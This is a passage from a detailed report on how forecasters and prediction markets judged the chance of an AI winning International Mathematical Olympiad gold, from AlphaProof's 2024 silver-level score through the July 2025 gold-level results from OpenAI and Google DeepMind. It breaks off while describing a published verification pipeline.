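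Burnham concluded that a system that could solve only this kind of hard problem was not yet "doing interesting math". He also thought such proofs would have limited use for mathematicians, who often want to know why a statement is true. Kim Morrison, who had once promised to be extremely impressed by a single point, disagreed about their usefulness. Morrison argued that mathematicians often guess that some smaller statement would help with a larger problem, and that a reliable "yes" would be valuable even if nobody could understand the proof.

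Others gave more weight to which problems AlphaProof had solved than to how it solved them. Van Doorn laughed at the code but called the solution to problem 6 "really impressive". A year later, when language models reached gold level, Epoch AI judged all five problems they solved to be significantly easier than the 2024 problem 6.

Both views seem right, but they suit different forecasts. The IMO gives no extra points for elegance, so a forecast of scores should count AlphaProof's proof as a full solution to a very hard problem. Burnham's reading is more useful for predicting which problems such a system would solve next. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but made no progress on one rated 35, which suggests that its success depended more on whether a problem could be worked through case by case than on how hard people found it. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper had only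 two hard and two medium problems.

Christiano's 2022 guesses about which problems suit machines fit the result well, since the two systems solved the geometry problem and problem 6, a functional equation, but neither combinatorics problem. Under his rule for picking the hardest problem on a paper, problem 3 was the hardest in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 did not qualify.

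## 2024: what the silver-level score was taken to say about gold

An online article first reported that DeepMind's systems had reached silver, but its publisher then retracted it. A trader linked to the article on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the play-money market on Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts, and warned that it was "possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking". Manifold shows a rise of about 20 percentage points in the market's probability beside that comment. DeepMind announced the result on July 25, 2024. Manifold shows a further rise of about 30 points beside a comment that links to the announcement and begins "It's over".

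### How far the forecasts moved

In a forum discussion of the announcement, a commenter gave the market price that day as 69 percent. Working backwards gives a rough price before the news. If the two rises were separate and nothing else moved the price, it was

69 − 30 − 20 = 19 percent.

If the 30 points already include the earlier 20, the price was 39 percent. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* described betting it down from 58 to 40 percent in early 2022.

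A move from 39 to 69 percent multiplies the odds by about 3.5, and a move from 19 to 69 percent multiplies them by about 9.5. So traders treated the silver-level score as about 3.5 to 9.5 times more likely if an AI was going to win gold by the end of 2025 than if not. That was a strong reaction, given that only one contest remained before then.

The first jump also suggests how much traders trusted the retracted article. Suppose the price started at 19 percent and would have returned there if the article was false, or risen to 69 percent if it was true. A price of 39 percent then implies that traders gave the article a (39 − 19) / (69 − 19) = 40 percent chance of being right. This estimate is rough because the announcement also contained details that the article may have lacked.

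Scott Alexander included the market in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). He first thought the jump was a reaction to "Strawberry", the nickname of OpenAI's new reasoning model o1, then noticed that it had come in July. He wrote that people "seemed genuinely surprised" by DeepMind's result. The release of o1 in September produced no comparable jump. The price stayed near 70 percent, and traders placed large standing orders of 10,000 units of play money each, one on "No" at 72 percent and one on "Yes" at 70 percent.

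Metaculus forecasters were less confident, but they were answering a harder question, about when an open-source AI would win gold. In October 2024, their median date was July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. Three years earlier, the median had been 2039. Their probability of success by the end of 2025 had risen from about 8 percent to roughly 40 percent.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 40 percent chance of gold by an open-source system, while Manifold's traders gave 70 percent for gold by any system. If the Metaculus forecasters had agreed with that 70 percent, their own forecast would imply a 57 percent chance that a gold-level system would be open source. That seems far too high, given that DeepMind had not released AlphaProof. Either many Metaculus forecasters were still overlooking the open-source condition, or they thought gold by any system was more likely than Manifold's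 traders did.

The lower quartile is also odd. No olympiad would take place between October 2024 and March 2025, so an open system could succeed in that time only by beating AlphaProof's score on the 2024 paper. A 25 percent chance of this is hard to defend, and the figure may partly reflect old forecasts that nobody had revised.

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened on August 2, eight days after DeepMind's announcement. By December its median forecast was November 2025, with quartiles of June 2025 and August 2026. Its 15 forecasters expected gold from a public language model sooner than the 281 on the older question expected it from an open-source AI. A model can be publicly available without being open source, which explains some of the gap, but it is risky to read much into the rest with so few forecasters.

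### One point short, or one problem short

The obvious argument for a high forecast was that DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point and would have another year to improve. But a score of 28 often falls further short than that. It would have earned gold in three of the ten contests from 2015 to 2024 (2015, 2017 and 2021) and in four of the ten before those. In 2022 it would have earned only bronze, because the silver cutoff was 29.

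A score of 29 would have been enough for gold in five of the ten contests from 2015 to 2024, compared with three for the actual score of 28. But AlphaProof produces complete formal proofs, which normally earn 7 points or none, so the next score it could expect to reach was 35. It therefore needed to solve one more problem, and the two it had left were both in combinatorics, where it had made no progress.

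Epoch AI found that eight of the previous ten IMO papers had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two as hard as problem 5 of 2024, so DeepMind was a bit unlucky with the 2024 paper. If its systems could solve everything except combinatorics problems of that difficulty, they would have scored at least 35 in seven of the ten years, which was enough for gold each time.

That assumption is much too generous because it treats one good performance on the other four problems as a guarantee. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaProof's results on past non-geometry IMO problems. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the number theory problems, 72.6 percent of the algebra and 20.3 percent of the combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of 50 geometry problems,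 or 84 percent.

The table uses these rates to give a rough estimate of the chance of gold without further improvement. It treats each problem as an independent draw at the rate for its subject, and assumes that gold requires four solutions in 30 percent of years and five in the rest. The middle row has the 2024 mix of two algebra problems, two combinatorics, one number theory and one geometry. The first row replaces one combinatorics problem with a geometry problem, and the last replaces one algebra problem with a combinatorics problem.

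| Combinatorics problems | At least 4 solved | At least 5 solved | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 36% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 12% |

For the 2024 mix, the last column comes from

0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.25.

The true figures are probably lower. The test set includes decades of older papers, which were generally easier, and the systems might do worse in years when a hard paper lowers the cutoff. The systems also used far more computing to reach these rates than fits comfortably into a contest session. Nobody outside DeepMind could have done this calculation in 2024, because Hubert and colleagues did not publish the rates until November 2025.

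Christiano reached a similar answer by judgment. He wrote in 2025 that his list of machine-friendly problem types was "a pretty good match for what happened last year", and that being able to solve those types would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. Since a score of 28 was enough in 30 percent of years, his estimate implies that such machines could solve four problems in a third to two thirds of those years. The table's 50 percent for at least four solutions is in the middle of that range.

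If either estimate is about right, a repeat of the 2024 performance could explain only a small part of the 69 percent price, so traders must have been betting mostly on improvement.

### What another year could change

AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions, so under contest conditions DeepMind's systems might have scored only the 7 points for geometry. Many people expected the slowness to be easy to fix. Like Epoch AI, a commenter in the forum discussion gave the time limit little weight, calling it "kind of a cop-out" because many computers could share the work.

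The later figures from Hubert and colleagues suggest that this was possible but expensive. Their largest budget averaged 500 days on one of Google's AI chips per problem. Squeezing that into 4.5 hours would take

500 × 24 / 4.5 ≈ 2,700 chips

for one problem, or 8,000 for the three problems of a session. AlphaProof's main training phase had used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days. Even 8,000 chips might not be enough, because AlphaProof retrained itself on variations of each problem in successive rounds, and later rounds depend on earlier ones. With 12 chip-hours per problem and no such retraining, it solved 43.7 percent of the past problems, compared with 58.3 percent at the largest budget. The three solutions from 2024 all came from the slow method.

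DeepMind also had an obvious reason to try again. In 2022, Christiano had imagined a developer getting a silver and then returning the next year "just to be able to say they did it." There were also candidates besides AlphaProof. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had also tried a system on the 2024 problems that reasoned in ordinary language and did not need anyone to translate them, with results that "showed great promise". When OpenAI announced o1 in September, a trader argued that a language model might need only more time to think about hard problems, not special mathematical training.

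In the discussion that Wieser started on the Lean forum, Kevin Buzzard first asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. By that evening he was asking what the next challenge should be, supposing the IMO would be "solved by this time next year". The forum commenter who had bet Michael Vassar $500 on gold by 2026 wrote that he now seemed very likely to win.

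Combinatorics was the most serious obstacle to gold. One participant on the Lean forum was puzzled that AlphaProof had failed at it, since a computer can count small cases by brute force and simulate games. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team answered that a simulation may suggest a good strategy but proves nothing unless it covers every possible move by the opponent.

AlphaProof couldn't prove the answer to the snail problem even though, according to Hubert and colleagues, Gemini guessed it correctly. Greg Burnham had suspected that AlphaProof never tried the right answer. Formal proofs in combinatorics are laborious for people too. Joseph Myers's Lean solution to the snail problem, finished in November 2024, was longer than any existing formal IMO solution in the two main Lean collections, and his solution to problem 3, finished a few weeks later, was longer still.

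Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* raised other doubts. When someone asked how an AI could fail to win gold, one trader replied that the 2025 problems might suit the system badly, that fitting the computation into 4.5 hours might be hard, and that DeepMind might decide not to pay for another attempt. The last possibility looked more plausible as months passed without DeepMind reporting AlphaProof results on other well-known contests. In early 2025, another trader in the same market argued that AlphaProof had been lucky in 2024 to get a functional equation as problem 6.

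DeepMind's experts had also translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand. This was a weaker reason for doubt, since Christiano's terms allowed hand translation as long as it didn't help with the solution.

The optimists were right that an AI would reach gold, but some were wrong about how. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems in prose within the two sessions, so neither a faster AlphaProof nor translation into Lean was needed. The trader who saw promise in o1 had picked the right kind of system, while another had wrongly expected that the winner "won't be just an LLM".

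The doubts about combinatorics were partly justified, since the models solved the easy combinatorics problem but not the very hard one. The 2025 paper had two combinatorics problems and a gold cutoff of 35, so a 2024 system that solved everything else would have scored 28 again and missed gold by 7 points. Epoch AI pointed out that no problem on the paper was close in difficulty to the hardest one AlphaProof had solved, so the contest did not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

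### Evidence on a bet it could not settle

The silver-level score left Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts formally open, because they had given probabilities only for gold and, in Christiano's case, for the hardest problem. One more point would not have changed this, because DeepMind's systems had exceeded the time limit and Christiano did not count partial credit. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by 2024?*, which applied the same criteria to only the 2023 and 2024 contests, resolved "No" on January 1, 2025. Its price had risen for a few hours after a post by DeepMind, and one trader wondered whether people expected another group to reveal something better.

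Christiano had decided in 2022 that a silver would change neither his wider views nor the score between the two men, but it could still be good evidence about gold. He had put "bronze or silver" at maybe 20 percent and gold at 8. If those outcomes are separate, he gave 28 percent to an AI reaching medal level at all, and once one had done so, his numbers imply a chance of gold of about

8 / 28 ≈ 29 percent.

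The calculation is crude because three of his four contests had already passed without a gold, but it shows that the news should have raised the probability a good deal, even on his own numbers.

He later said that the pattern of solved and unsolved problems matched his expectations, but in 2025 he also said that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. His 8 percent chance of gold puts gold at about the 92nd percentile, if progress is measured on a single scale. By his own account, then, progress had fallen just short of what he thought gold required.

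People on Yudkowsky's side drew attention to the odds. In MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute that he co-founded reported the rise in the Manifold price alongside the two men's forecasts from 2021. The commenter who quoted the 69 percent price guessed that Yudkowsky could now expect to win more than half a bit of credibility. Using the agreed scoring, in which he would gain one bit from a gold and lose about 0.13 bits otherwise, the expected gain was

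0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 ≈ 0.65 bits.

On the day of the announcement, the market's creator also changed its title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". The old title had left unclear whether the 2025 contest counted, which mattered much more now that gold seemed within reach. Traders then argued over whether a system finished after the July 2025 contest could still qualify. The creator decided to keep the end-of-year deadline unless Yudkowsky said otherwise.

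## Late 2024 to July 2025: the last forecasts before the contest

In the year after DeepMind's silver-level score, traders on Manifold became almost certain that an AI would reach gold by the end of 2025, and then lost much of that confidence. The price in the main market reached 91 percent in February 2025 but had fallen to 45 percent three days before the contest. Much of the argument was about reasoning models, a new kind of language model that did extremely well on contests with short answers but, at first, very badly on proofs.

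### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced the first of these models, o1, on September 12, 2024. Unlike earlier chatbots, o1 produces a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI shows users only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. The model's scores rose with more training and with more time to think about each problem.

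OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The AIME has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 11.1 problems on average, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. When OpenAI took o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the score rose to 12.5. OpenAI unveiled o1's successor, o3, on December 20. It scored 96.7 percent, missing only one question, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024).

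Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025. Older Gemini models answered immediately, but the new ones can run their network tens of thousands of times before responding, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google also used reinforcement learning, focusing on rewards that a program can verify.

Taking the most common of 64 answers works for the AIME because a program can compare numbers. It doesn't work for proofs, because two proofs can reach the same conclusion when only one of them is valid. Training runs into the same difficulty. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest with the same format as the IMO, is a good example. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

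[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + ... + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which equals 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that tries a few cases like this will soon guess that the answer is all even numbers, and it will be right. The case n = 2 even proves that odd values of k fail. But a contestant must also prove that every even k works for every n, and no amount of checking cases can do that. If a training program looks only at the final answer, it rewards the guess as much as the proof.

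Terence Tao, the Fields medalist who advises the AIMO Prize, described this problem in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*. A numerical answer gives a clear signal of success or failure, he said, but a long proof needs either Lean or a person to check it, and nobody could hire enough people to grade billions of training attempts. He also pointed out that errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong at 10 percent of steps, its chance of getting through a 20-step proof is

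0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

### The USAMO tests

The first careful test of these models on new olympiad proofs came in March 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave six reasoning models the USAMO problems within hours of their release, so the models were very unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on their countries' IMO teams or reached the last stage of selection. They practised on three 2024 problems, then marked anonymised answers, with two graders for each problem. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so they wrote their own and gave partial credit for significant progress.

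The best model, DeepSeek's R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42. OpenAI's o3-mini came last with 0.9. OpenAI's o1-pro, whose attempts cost $203, scored 1.2, the same as QwQ, a small open model whose attempts cost 42 cents. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks.

Flawed logic was the most common error. The models also called essential steps "trivial", assumed that patterns in small cases would continue, and often repeated the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Some mistakes looked like side effects of training on short answers. On problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then gave 2 as the answer, apparently because its training had favored single-number answers. The models always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas people usually know when they have failed.

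Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing the human graders with o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Although both models had the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points where the human graders gave 1.2, and its own proofs 19.5 where they gave 0.9. This was arguably a worse sign for language models than the scores themselves, because a reliable automatic grader would have removed the training problem that Tao described, and simple prompts clearly didn't produce one. The experiment did not rule out that a company might train a better grader, and Google wrote in its technical report that it was already using rewards generated by models as well as verifiable ones.

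Scores soon rose, and the best of the eleven models in a later version of the study scored around 30 percent. In early April, a trader on Manifold put Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at about 25 percent. Another trader was suspicious because the evaluation came two weeks after the contest. But Google lists January 2025 as the end of the model's training data, so that data probably did not include the solutions. Longer reasoning may account for part of the improvement, because Petrov and colleagues doubled the limit on reasoning length for several models, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

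The better models still had odd weaknesses. The eleven models solved the geometry problem in 9 of 44 attempts, always by long algebraic calculation. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, one model cited results that the graders could not find anywhere.

In May, Google's blog post *Gemini 2.5* announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before responding. Google called its USAMO score "impressive". Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) gives the score as 49.4 percent, or about 21 out of 42 points. The best score on that exam had therefore risen from 2 points to about 21 in two months. However, only selected testers could use Deep Think, and the IMO's hardest problems are sometimes a bit harder than the USAMO's.

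Results on other contests suggest that the models were weak at difficult proofs rather than at proofs in general. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs from June, 87.5 percent of proofs were correct for the preliminary round of the British olympiad, 78.3 percent for the final round, and 35.1 percent for a set of USAMO problems. The gap has since almost closed, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 98.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO.

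### The forecasts and their dates

Saved copies of market pages can be older than the dates attached to them, so the dates below, all in 2025, are based partly on the comments and charts on each page.

| Source | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold by the end of 2025 | About 85% in early January, 91% in February, 45% on July 12 |
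| Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* | Gold on the 2025 paper within the students' time limit, reported by August 20 | 52% between April and mid-June, 44% around July 1 |
| Kalshi | An AI wins gold before 2026, according to the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | 30% around late April |
| Metaculus | A publicly available language model reaches gold | Median of December 2025, on March 9 |
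| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins gold | Median of April 2026, on February 28 |

The price in the second Manifold market probably fell further before the results came out. The market had 216 traders when the price was 52 percent and 294 when it was 44 percent. An undated copy shows 318 traders and a price of 38 percent. The number of traders only grows, so the 38 percent price came later, probably in July.

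Metaculus's question about public language models had only 21 forecasters in March. Their lower and upper quartiles were June 2025 and September 2026, and they gave a 9.6 percent chance that no such model would win gold before 2030. Their median was about a month later than in December, even though o3 had come out in the meantime.

The older Metaculus question had 284 forecasters, but many of their forecasts were clearly out of date. On February 28, the community gave a 25 percent chance that an open-source AI had won gold by February 4, which everyone could see had not happened. Linear interpolation puts about 26 percent of the probability before February 28 and 44 percent before the end of the year. Removing the dates that had already passed leaves a probability for the rest of 2025 of

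(0.44 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 24 percent.

This is a better estimate of what the forecasters could consistently have believed than the 44 percent suggested by the raw figures.

### Why money markets were lower

In spring 2025, a trader on Manifold pointed out that "money markets" stood at 30 percent while Manifold stood at 70 percent. Another replied that the money markets were probably about open-source AI, which was roughly right, although those markets' rules were less clear.

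Kalshi let the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets decide the outcome. The crypto-based exchange Polymarket had similar rules. According to the version reproduced in Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*, any AI could win, but proof that one had "won the challenge/prize" would come from the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. Both required openness, and the Grand Challenge's committee had long been inactive. A closed system from Google or OpenAI could reach gold without satisfying either.

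Trading on Polymarket eventually totaled about $1.0 million, but Accrue's page lists no price from before the contest. Kalshi's market was much smaller, with $88,019 traded by the time the price was 30 cents.

Traders on the two kinds of market did not need to disagree about AI at all. If everyone thought an AI had a 70 percent chance of gold, a price of 30 percent would make sense if the named bodies had a

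0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43 percent

chance of recognising it. That seems a reasonable guess given those rules, so the Kalshi price is poor evidence that people with real money at stake were more sceptical about the technology.

### Why Manifold's price fell

The price in the main market had jumped to about 85 percent after o3's announcement, which some traders thought was an overreaction. One asked in January whether people had forgotten that AlphaProof had caused the first jump and "hasn't made any noise since July". Another answered that DeepMind would probably have news around the next contest and that reasoning models could make up for some of AlphaProof's weaknesses. The same trader correctly predicted that "probably a couple labs will get Gold this year".

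By spring, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at about 82 percent, and a trader asked what the case for "No" still was. One trader replied that AlphaProof still had problems with combinatorics and speed, and dismissed o3 because of the poor USAMO results. Another pointed out that Petrov and colleagues had tested only the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI was also unlikely to limit itself to such a cheap model in a serious attempt at the IMO.

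It was also unclear how the bet would be settled. In January, one trader had argued that if o3-mini reached gold on the 2024 problems, Christiano and Yudkowsky should accept that as a win. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky said he expected that he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled, but he did not say whether an attempt late in the year would count.

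Christiano later set out his conditions in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If the company attempted the paper within a week of the contest, he would also assume that it had not adjusted its system after a failure, unless there was clear evidence that it had. But if the company would not say how long the system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that it had taken more than 4.5 hours, so a real gold-level score could fail to meet his conditions.

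The second Manifold market helps separate the two kinds of doubt because its settlement did not depend on Christiano or Yudkowsky. The main market fell 37 points, from about 82 percent in spring to 45 percent on July 12. The second market fell from roughly 70 percent to 44 percent around July 1, a drop of 26 points, or about 70 percent of the main market's fall. So most of the main market's drop probably came from doubts that an AI could reach gold within the time limit, and the rest may have come from traders becoming less hopeful about lenient settlement. This split is approximate because the dates don't match exactly.

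The most likely explanation for the loss of confidence is the lack of news. The contest was getting closer, and DeepMind had still not shown that AlphaProof could work faster or solve hard combinatorics problems. The poor USAMO scores alone do not explain the drop, because a trader had posted them on the second market before another described Manifold as being at 70 percent. Tao's interview can't explain most of it either, because that market had fallen to 52 percent before the interview came out on June 15 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Terence Tao*, 2025). Deep Think's score in May should have pushed the price up, but if it did, the effect didn't last.

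Traders also worried that people who proposed problems for the IMO would test them on language models and change any that the models could solve. One trader saw no reason for this, since contestants can't use AI during the exam.

### Tao's prediction

Tao told Fridman that there would be a proposal for an official AI olympiad, in which AI systems would receive the problems at the same time as the students, have the same time limit, and write their proofs in ordinary language for the same judges. Fridman hoped this would happen at the next IMO, but Tao answered, "It won't happen this IMO," and explained that AI systems did not yet do well enough within the time limit.

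One trader took this to mean that AI could not solve the problems in 4.5 hours per session, suspected that Tao had inside information, and bet on "No". The trader's reading went a bit further than what Tao said. Tao's prediction was about an official event, but he based it on a judgment about AI's ability, which proved wrong a month later when language models reached gold level within the students' time limit.

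Tao was probably thinking mainly of AlphaProof. He had just criticised it for using three days of Google's computing on a single school problem, and said the approach did not scale. He was not pessimistic about AI in mathematics more generally. In the same interview he recalled predicting in print that AI would collaborate on research-level papers by 2026, and said this had already begun.

### Burnham's forecast

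Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, gave the most detailed forecast of the period shortly before the contest on July 15 and 16. He treated AlphaProof and language models separately and distinguished high scores from evidence of new abilities.

He gave AlphaProof, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a 70 percent chance of gold. Almost all of this came from the possibility that the exam would have at most one hard combinatorics problem, so that the system could "grind" through five or six problems with long calculations and case-by-case proofs. Extra geometry problems would also help. He gave AlphaProof only a 5 percent chance of showing impressive creativity, because in 2024 it had solved its hardest problem by brute force and failed on the two that seemed to need a new idea.

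Seven of the previous ten papers had fewer than two combinatorics problems at least as hard as the 2024 snail problem, which matches Burnham's 70 percent. If he based his forecast on that share, he was assuming that AlphaProof would almost always solve enough of the other problems, and its later published success rates do not support that assumption. But he may have expected AlphaProof to improve. He was surprised that Google had not entered it in the USAMO or the Putnam, the leading American university contest, and suggested that Google might have stopped investing in it or found further progress too expensive. He meant his forecast to apply to Google's best system, whether or not Google published a result.

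This helps to reconcile his 70 percent with the market's 45. Burnham did not care about the time limit, and he set aside the possibility that Google would stay silent. If AlphaProof had been the only route to gold, the two figures would agree if there was a

0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64 percent

chance that Google would announce the result and that it would meet the market's conditions.

Burnham gave a 60 percent chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems and so reach bronze or silver level. He based this on the USAMO, where the best public models could solve problems 1 and 4. They sometimes earned a point on other problems, but when he read their solutions, these points seemed accidental. Deep Think had also solved problem 2, which he considered similar in style and difficulty to the number theory problem that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO.

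He thought language models could solve four problems in total if the two medium problems on the new paper both mainly required careful use of known techniques, but might solve only two if both needed creativity, like the snail problem. He had given the snail problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times, and it had failed every time.

He gave a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. He had seen little sign of either ability and would be surprised to see one so soon after the spring results, though he thought it might happen the following year. He also warned that a model might solve a hard problem by recalling an obscure article. On problem 3 of the USAMO, models had identified a connection to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic that the organisers probably didn't expect any student to know, but this wasn't enough to solve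 the problem.

These numbers gave a language model almost no chance of gold in a typical year. A model that solves five of the six problems must solve at least one of problems 3 and 6, which are usually the hardest. Burnham's forecast therefore implied at most a 5 percent chance of five solutions, and gold had required five solutions in seven of the previous ten years. He had considered that reinforcement learning might produce a sudden improvement, as it had in games, but gave this little weight because no public model showed one. Unreleased language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems that week.

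## July 2025: the first gold-level scores

Students took the 2025 IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast on July 15 and 16. Four companies then reported results on the same six problems: OpenAI on July 19, Google DeepMind on July 21, ByteDance on July 23 and the start-up Harmonic on July 28. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff, from language models that wrote their proofs in prose. Harmonic reported five complete formal proofs in Lean. ByteDance also used Lean and reached silver level by the deadline. The first tests of public models had given no indication of gold-level results.

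### The public models

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested public language models immediately after the problems came out. Two human judges marked each proof, as in the March USAMO test, which some of the same researchers had run. Unlike in March, each model first wrote 32 proofs of a problem and compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the judges. The scores below are averages over four such winners per problem. The table leaves out problem 6, on which every model scored zero.

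| Model | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (released after the contest) | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available at the time of the contest, fell almost 6 points short of the 19 a human contestant needed for bronze. Using tournaments to select proofs had already raised the models' scores a lot. One judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that without selection the models would have scored below 10 percent, or about 4 points. Gemini still sometimes cited theorems that don't exist, and Grok 4 often gave an answer with no explanation.

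Reports differ on whether any of the older models completely solved a problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that none did. Epoch AI looked at the best of Gemini's four answers instead of the average and counted problem 3 as solved.

### OpenAI's model

Alexander Wei, whose 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark had been far too low, announced OpenAI's result. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes his statement, which describes the system as an "experimental reasoning LLM". The system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet. It solved problems 1 to 5.

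Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power while the model worked on each problem. His colleague Noam Brown said the model was not built for the olympiad, although the team had collected high-quality mathematical data to train it. Brown also said that OpenAI had found new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, a difficulty Terence Tao had described as an obstacle a month earlier. OpenAI did not explain how it had overcome this difficulty.

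Brown said that the new model thought for hours, while o1 had thought for seconds. Wei estimated that top human solvers take about 1 minute on a MATH problem, 10 on an AIME problem and 100 on an IMO problem. The IMO estimate is close to the average of 90 minutes per problem that contestants are given.

Three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on a score. OpenAI also published the proofs so that other mathematicians could check them. The proofs are written in clipped, often ungrammatical sentences. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that clean, expected proofs are quick to grade, but that coordinators must work through a messy or unusual one to decide whether it is valid and how many points to deduct for any gap. These decisions matter for OpenAI's result because losing a single point would have reduced it to silver level.

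The model submitted nothing for problem 6. Wei said the model "knew" it did not have a correct solution, and that this ability had been an early sign that the research was working. In March, by contrast, the public models had presented their answers to every USAMO problem as correct.

### Google DeepMind's model

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, the mode it had announced in May. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved the same five problems within the students' time limit. Unlike AlphaProof in 2024, it worked directly from the official text. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, adds that the model had no tools or internet access, a detail missing from Google's announcement.

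Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, a method Google calls parallel thinking. Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" to mathematics problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions.

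Google did not say whether the model could look up those solutions during the exam or had only trained on them. Students also study old solutions, but they can't bring them into the exam. The collection could not have contained official solutions to the new problems, so the model still had to solve them itself, but it might have been able to consult useful examples of similar arguments.

IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' scripts. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. Google said in its announcement that this review covered only the answers, not the system or the process that produced them. Google's marks therefore had better outside support than OpenAI's, although one grader disputed in *IMO 2025* (2025) that a check by a few coordinators amounts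 to official grading. The public had to rely on each company's word about the time limit and the other exam conditions.

Neither announcement gave the model's size, the computing power it used, the number of solutions it explored in parallel or the full instructions it received, so nobody outside the companies could tell how much the results had cost or whether either model would usually score 35 on that exam.

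The result surprised people inside Google too. Thang Luong, who led the project, had told executives to expect bronze or silver, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Greg Burnham, who was outside Google, had made a similar forecast and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve problem 3 or 6. The 2025 exam helped the models because problem 3 had a MOHS difficulty rating of only 25, which is more typical of problem 2 or 5.

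### A published procedure for a public model

Two researchers soon showed that a public model could do far better than MathArena's scores suggested. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, started with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They noticed that it almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, which is too few for a typical IMO problem. Their procedure splits the work into several requests:

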